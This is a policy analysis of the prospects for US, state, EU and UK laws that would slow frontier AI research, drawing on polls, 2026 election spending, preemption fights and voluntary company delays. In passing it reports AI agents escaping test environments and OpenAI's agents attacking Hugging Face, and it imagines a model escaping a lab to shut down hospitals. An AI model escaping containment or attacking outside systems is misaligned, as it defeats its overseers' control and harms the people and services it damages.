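These polls hardly test whether people would pay for a slowdown. Quinnipiac's question mentions slower AI development, but people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see that as a drawback. The Fox News question does mention China, but voters could choose a "careful" approach without being told that the US might lose the lead. A harder test would give respondents the earlier estimate that the example rule costs 0.6% of GDP in its first year, or about $570 per person. Support would presumably fall, but nobody knows by how much.

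Warnings about economic growth may hurt a bill's chances more than warnings about competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most adults in the AP-NORC poll said economic growth should be a very or extremely important aim of AI policy. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

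### Why agreement may not move votes

Politicians respond to opinions that decide elections, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters and 64% think AI is developing too fast. If 1% of that group would switch parties over it, about 1,900 votes would change. A single data-centre project that employs 2,500 local builders could offset those votes. Fox News found in 2026 that voters consider AI regulation urgent, but they can still vote on prices or health care.

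Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, the political scientist Matt Levendusky sees an opportunity for politicians in this kind of result, saying that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". He may be right, but a politician who acts first also takes the blame if the law goes wrong.

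People who agree that AI is dangerous may have different dangers in mind. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The first group might be satisfied with a law against selling dangerous tools, which would not restrict AI R&D.

A partisan gap is also growing. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity. The liberal share has since risen to 61%, while the conservative share is 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A September 2026 poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. This hurts any bill that needs six Republican senators, because if slowing AI becomes a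 Democratic cause, those senators could lose a primary for supporting it, even though most Republican voters say AI is moving too fast.

### The reception of the Sanders-Casar bill

The Sanders-Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress that couldn't agree even on much weaker rules, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The new majority makes a hearing more likely, but the president is as unlikely to sign the bill as before.

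Democrats don't agree on what they want either, and Franzen sees no single AI mandate in their victory. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and testing. That could mean a temporary pause or just a strict licensing law. Other Democrats are working on audits. The new majority can investigate companies and hold up nominations without Trump's consent. These powers might force companies to reveal more about their research but wouldn't limit it.

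Some people inside the companies want the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and Steinhauser called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

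When a group that fears superintelligence won't support a bill to ban it, undecided senators have an excuse to vote no. The sponsors could win more support by splitting the bill. One that only created the new department and gave it power to inspect companies might attract the Alliance and some Republicans. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders, so the potential coalition is wider than the list of sponsors.

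In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official language. Opponents of the bill can now describe its ban on superintelligence as a ban on everything the government calls by that name, including chatbots.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies and the White House want it because they prefer one national standard to 50 different ones. Opponents fear that Congress will cancel the state laws and replace them with very little.

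The Senate struck a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were circulating new language by November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The administration's later steps were not statutes either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Such steps can still have an effect, as when Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

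In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would require leading AI companies to undergo an audit twice a year and, in exchange, bar states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

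Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state limit on research compute seems to fall outside these areas, though a company would surely argue otherwise in court. In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. This should win over Democrats but might lose Republican votes, because it removes much of what companies hoped to gain from a federal law.

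Voters tend to support letting states regulate AI. In AIPI's poll, only 16% would bar states from doing so, while half would let them act until Congress does. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one. Both groups favour regulation, but the margins are large, and the Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that politicians are aware of this support.

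Federal preemption of state AI laws matters to a slowdown because states can pass such laws without Trump's signature. California could apply the example rule to the companies based there, and it already has an office that receives their safety reports. Companies could then move research to Texas, which is much easier than moving it abroad, so a state law would probably work best as a model for Congress.

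### Growth, share prices, jobs and accidents

An administration that credits AI for fast economic growth won't want to interfere with the technology. The strongest argument against interfering comes from a Hoover Institution essay that compares overregulating AI to China's resistance to railways and factories in the nineteenth century. That resistance left China poorer and militarily weak. Like Barnett's comparison with electricity, this is a better argument against a lasting ban than against a ten-month delay.

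Falling share prices may frighten legislators more than lost growth, because people see them at once. Smith reports that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion of market value in the days after the midterms. The election changed expectations about much more than AI, so the fall doesn't measure what investors think a slowdown would cost, but opponents will still use it that way. If investors have already allowed for stricter rules, passing them should cause a smaller fall.

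Job losses would make voters angrier at AI without necessarily helping the example rule pass. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll want the government to make protecting workers a priority. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, worries about self-driving trucks taking his job. But the example rule would give companies more AI services to sell, and those services might replace workers faster in the short run. Voters who had lost their jobs would be more likely to demand retraining, taxes on AI companies or a ban on driverless trucks than the example rule.

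An accident is the most likely reason for Congress to act quickly, but it would have to be worse than the attack on Hugging Face, which was followed by a voluntary accord. Congress's response would depend as much on the cause as on the damage. If criminals used a public model to shut down hospitals, Congress would probably restrict sales and require better security, whereas it would have an obvious reason to restrict work inside laboratories if an unreleased model escaped from one and did the same damage.

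### Asking a court instead

Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to restrict AI development without new legislation. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

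A judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice, so in theory one ruling could halt development of the most advanced AI models even though Congress won't. But private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. The judge would also have to decide which models the order covers and then supervise research at five companies. California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and this looks like a good example. An order halting development is therefore very unlikely. If the case survives long enough, however, the plaintiffs could demand internal safety documents that might persuade legislators.

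### Europe and Britain

The European Union has stronger AI rules than the United States, but changing them takes a long time. The European Commission must propose a law, and then the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population, must agree to it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Removing its exemption for research on models before they reach the market would be the most useful change for a slowdown. But the EU has recently been moving away from stricter regulation, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's duties.

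The Commission can act sooner under its existing powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents escaped from test environments. If the Commission concludes that the research exemption prevents it from acting, it will have a strong argument for closing that gap in the law.

Britain could pass a law fastest. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually get a bill through, and the unelected House of Lords can delay it by only about a year. However, Business Quarter reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill, although in September a parliamentary committee called for a bill. A British law would also have the least effect on the frontier, because Britain has little to restrict apart from Google DeepMind, which is based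 in London but belongs to an American company that could move the work.

### Ranking the regimes

The next table ranks possible federal laws by their chance of passing before January 2029. The chances are rough judgements, based on the fact that only a few per cent of bills in Congress become law, and are higher for measures with sponsors in both parties or the support of AI companies. "Serious accident" means one that kills many people or shuts down an essential service, and that investigators trace to a frontier model. The delays come from the earlier calculations.

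| Law | Delay to the end of takeoff | Chance of passing | Chance after a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits and incident reports | None directly | 40% | 75% |
| Government tests, with power to block a release | Depends on refusals | 15% | 45% |
| 60- to 90-day wait before new models do AI R&D | 2–5 months | 6% | 20% |
| Example rule | 10 months | 3% | 10% |
| 12-month pause on frontier training | 5–11 months | 2% | 15% |
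| Freeze on each company's total compute | 14 months | 1% | 3% |
| Lasting superintelligence ban | As long as it holds | Under 1% | 3% |

An audit requirement comes first because it already has sponsors in both parties and the leading companies have promised outside audits. Trump could sign such a law and call it his Accord. The dispute over state laws is the main reason the chance of enactment isn't higher.

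A power to block releases is popular, but it would let officials keep a finished product off the market, which the White House sees as losing the AI race. The waiting period ranks above the example rule because Anthropic's chief executive supports it and companies could keep selling their newest models. The example rule has no obvious group of supporters, since companies would lose most of their research compute and few voters know what AI R&D is.

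In normal times, a pause is less likely than the example rule, since fewer people want AI stopped than slowed and investors would strongly oppose it. After an accident, a pause becomes the more likely of the two, because legislators could explain it in one sentence and inspectors could enforce it with little preparation. A freeze on total compute would hurt builders, chip makers and customers as well as AI companies, so it would unite more opponents than any other temporary limit. The superintelligence ban would face the same opponents as a pause, plus people who would accept a delay but not a permanent loss.

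The law most likely to pass would not delay AI progress by itself, but its wording could make later limits easier to enforce. If Congress required auditors to keep logs of how companies use their compute, officials could enforce the example rule within weeks of an emergency vote. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could add that requirement now, at little cost to companies that already track their chips.

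## Comparing the influence of AI safety advocates with other forces

AI safety advocates, who campaign for limits on AI mainly because of catastrophic risk, wrote many of the proposals for slowing it down, but they bring far fewer votes than other groups. Larger groups, such as unions, state officials or AI companies, also backed most of their successful campaigns, so counting those successes overstates the advocates' influence.

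### The record since 2023

| Event | What supporters wanted | What followed | Who else pushed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No company paused | AI researchers and executives, including Elon Musk |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety duties, with a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | The governor vetoed it | The actors' union, Musk |
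| US Senate vote, July 2025 | No moratorium on state AI laws | Senators removed it, 99–1 | Governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups, musicians |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | It became law | Anthropic, and experts the governor appointed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety duties and a similar ban on risky releases | It became law without the ban | Legislators of both parties |
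| AI company employees' letter, July 2026 | Government help in preparing ways to pace AI | A voluntary accord with no speed limit | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | Recognition that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | Its share sale went ahead | Some people who want faster AI |

Advocates succeeded mostly when they asked for less. The 2023 letter called on companies to pause and on governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't, but neither acted. The request was also easy for opponents to attack. R Street's *Stop the AI Pause* argued that delay would cost medical advances and help China, and described the request as a freeze on AI research and deployment, although the letter covered only the training of the most powerful models.

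The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, after supporters had given up the provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after similar concessions. Advocates still deserve a lot of credit for both laws, because without their work, neither legislature would likely have had a frontier AI bill to pass.

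AI safety advocates deserve less credit for the 99–1 vote against the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a compromise with the moratorium's sponsor, then abandoned it because she thought it would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected. Advocates lobbied against the moratorium, but it would probably have failed without them.

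*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories of the employees' letter of July 2026 included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist. The 1,134 signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which places the need to pace AI "at some point in the future", so a company could agree to that without changing its current work.

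The Center for AI Safety organised the statement against Anthropic, which was published on 18 November and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81 billion. The training delay came 11 days later. The statement may have added to the pressure on Anthropic, but the order of events is weak evidence that it caused the delay.

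### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by super PACs focused on AI. Groups on the industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Results in November |
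|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Light rules and one national law | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, technology workers, teachers' unions | To make AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

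Other totals measure different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, about $170 million of it from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million from safety groups and individual donors by mid-October. *The AI Election* (Tech Oversight, 2026) estimates that campaigns in 136 races spent $60 million on ads about holding technology companies to account. Many of those ads were about data centres and the cost of living, and Tech Oversight wants Democrats to believe that this message wins. None of these figures is an estimate of spending on ads made with AI, which could be about any subject.

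The most expensive contest was the June primary for a House seat in New York, described in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act and the candidate the industry disliked most, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who held similar views and also campaigned on AI safety.

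All ten candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together or Guardrails Alliance in November lost. Counted separately for each group, that is 11 losses out of 11, because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the Democratic wave.

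Public First's results suggest that the wave mattered more than AI money. It supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, and Gage names four Democrats who won and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If AI money had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. The Republican losses are also a problem for advocates, who need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. The winning Democrats include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now sit in Congress.

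Money may matter more by frightening politicians than by changing election results. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he wanted to prevent a repeat of 2024, when crypto money influenced most candidates' positions on regulation. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) similarly predicts that members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less. That would help advocates by removing an obstacle to regulation in general, but it would not create support for a limit on research.

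The safety side's money isn't independent of the industry either. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, nearly as much as the combined spending of all the super PACs that want stricter rules. On the other side, Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of an employee revolt at OpenAI. The group finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, so the missing donation probably changed little in 2026, but it could matter in 2028.

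### Stronger forces with other aims

Campaigns against data centres had the clearest success of the election. Stan reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

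These campaigns could slow AI without intending to. If a frontier company lost 45% of the growth in its compute throughout takeoff, Gan's equation gives a delay of about two months, a fifth of what the example rule would add. This is probably an overestimate, because the moratoria may be brief and companies can build elsewhere or give customers less compute. But two months is longer than any delay advocates have achieved directly so far.

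It is less clear how much AI affected votes for Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people said this of other issues, such as the cost of living. In another poll, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the single most important issue, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Both results can be right, since a voter can consider many issues major but only one the most important.

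Company leaders can change the debate faster than anyone else. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first essay on pacing on a Saturday morning in September, and that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had already dissented. Advocates had asked for a slowdown for three years without getting that response. However, company leaders also choose what they agree to, and the accord that most of their companies signed two weeks later contained no limit on speed.

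National security officials can sometimes act without Congress. Parekh writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. If that account is right, officials restricted AI companies within a few weeks, which supporters of SB 1047 couldn't do in a year. But taking a model off the market doesn't stop research inside the company, and officials who worry about China may want that research to go faster.

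Accidents persuade people whom advocates can't. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many people becoming far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Advocates are useful at such a moment if they have a policy ready. The AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals for domestic pacing, which it published the next month. Much of the later debate used those proposals, a remarkable influence for a few people working for a week. Such a small effort also means that Congress would have had very little to work from if the accident had been worse.

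Some advocates can also reach the White House. Vice President Vance read the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The administration still opposes slowing AI despite this access.

The next table rates each force on two questions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Force | Power to get a law passed | Interest in limiting AI R&D |
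|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Low | High |
| Company leaders | High | Mixed, and strongest for limits that bind their rivals |
| Unions and populists | High among Democrats | Low, they care more about jobs and who controls AI |
| Data-centre campaigns | Very high locally | Low, though fewer chips would slow research |
| Child-safety groups | High in both parties | Very low, they want safer products |
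| National security officials | High | Mixed, they want both control and a lead over China |
| A serious accident | Very high for a few months | Depends on the cause |

AI safety advocates are the only group with a strong and steady interest in restricting research inside AI companies, which is the restriction that would slow takeoff. Without them, Congress would probably still regulate AI, but it would be much less likely to restrict this research.

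### Persuading companies instead

Advocates could also try to get companies to slow down voluntarily. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Lifland expects this delay of at least six weeks to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The two numbers differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run and carried on with most of its other research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, and its supply of chips keeps growing. It loses only the help the new model would have given during those six weeks. If, for illustration, the new model made research 7% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 7% of 42 days, or about three days. Even if the model made research 20% faster, the loss would be only about a week. Anthropic could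 recover part of that, because a run that starts in January can use better methods and more chips.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is considering how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, whereas Lifland is considering how long it postpones dangerous AI. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up half its lead. A voluntary delay can therefore greatly weaken a company's competitive position and still give the public almost no extra time.

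A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This could slow the company more than the training delay does, because it reduces capabilities research itself.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones is a small step. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Gould and Bostock estimated only 37 days. They also conclude that Amodei's proposals, including the longer wait he wants in law, wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

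Amodei expects voluntary steps to spread in a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. This is believable for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but a company that gave up its lead to attract recruits would be sacrificing much more. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which is also the one speeding up the field.

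Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company limit what it gives up in a pause by stopping its frontier training, moving the staff to safety and products, and resuming if its rivals don't follow. It would be hard to decide when the pause had failed, because rivals might say they were considering one too, and Irving concedes that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. The risk to a company's share price may be smaller than executives fear. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delay.

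A law would delay AI progress far longer than these voluntary steps but is much less likely to happen. By the earlier estimates, the example rule has a 3% chance of passing before January 2029 and would cause a ten-month delay if it did. A campaign that raised this chance to 4% would add 1% of ten months, or about three days, to the expected delay, which equals the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. A well-run campaign seems capable of adding that one percentage point, so law looks like the better target, provided it comes before takeoff is over. The two approaches also support each other, because a company that already keeps a voluntary limit has less reason to fight a law that would impose it on competitors.

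### Whether company support serves the incumbents

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the AI race. A law that required every company to do the testing Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf also expects the companies to capture their embedded evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

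Even if Karpf is right about who benefits, that is a weak reason to reject a slowdown, because a rule can benefit both an incumbent and the public. Economists call an alliance of self-interested and moral supporters "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal sellers and religious campaigners who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The example rule might also suit a leading company, since the company with the most chips would keep the most research compute, but the rule would still cut everyone's research.

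A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports limits that go against its own interests. Anthropic's training delay passes that test to a small extent, but endorsing a specific cap on its own research compute would pass it far more convincingly. OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested common limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until researchers get better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but less than other options, partly because companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

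### Disagreement among supporters

AI safety advocates disagree about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developer in the lead. These strategies conflict because supporters of the first see Anthropic as part of the problem, while supporters of the second want it to win. Supporters of a slowdown are also split between pacing, a pause and a ban. Legislators who hear conflicting requests from people worried about the same danger may settle for audits, which no advocates oppose.

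The wider coalition has even less in common. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the new majority to split because many different kinds of Democrats won. Hashim is more hopeful and predicts that Congress will pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. That seems too optimistic, given Trump's preference for voluntary commitments. Even if Hashim is right, a company could keep automating its research while it waited for approval to sell the results.

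Irwin and colleagues also think voters will judge Democrats in 2028 by whether AI policy has affected their daily lives. This gives the party a reason to start with electricity bills, jobs and children's chatbots, where people can see a difference. Voters would notice almost no effect from a cap on AI R&D, even if it worked perfectly.
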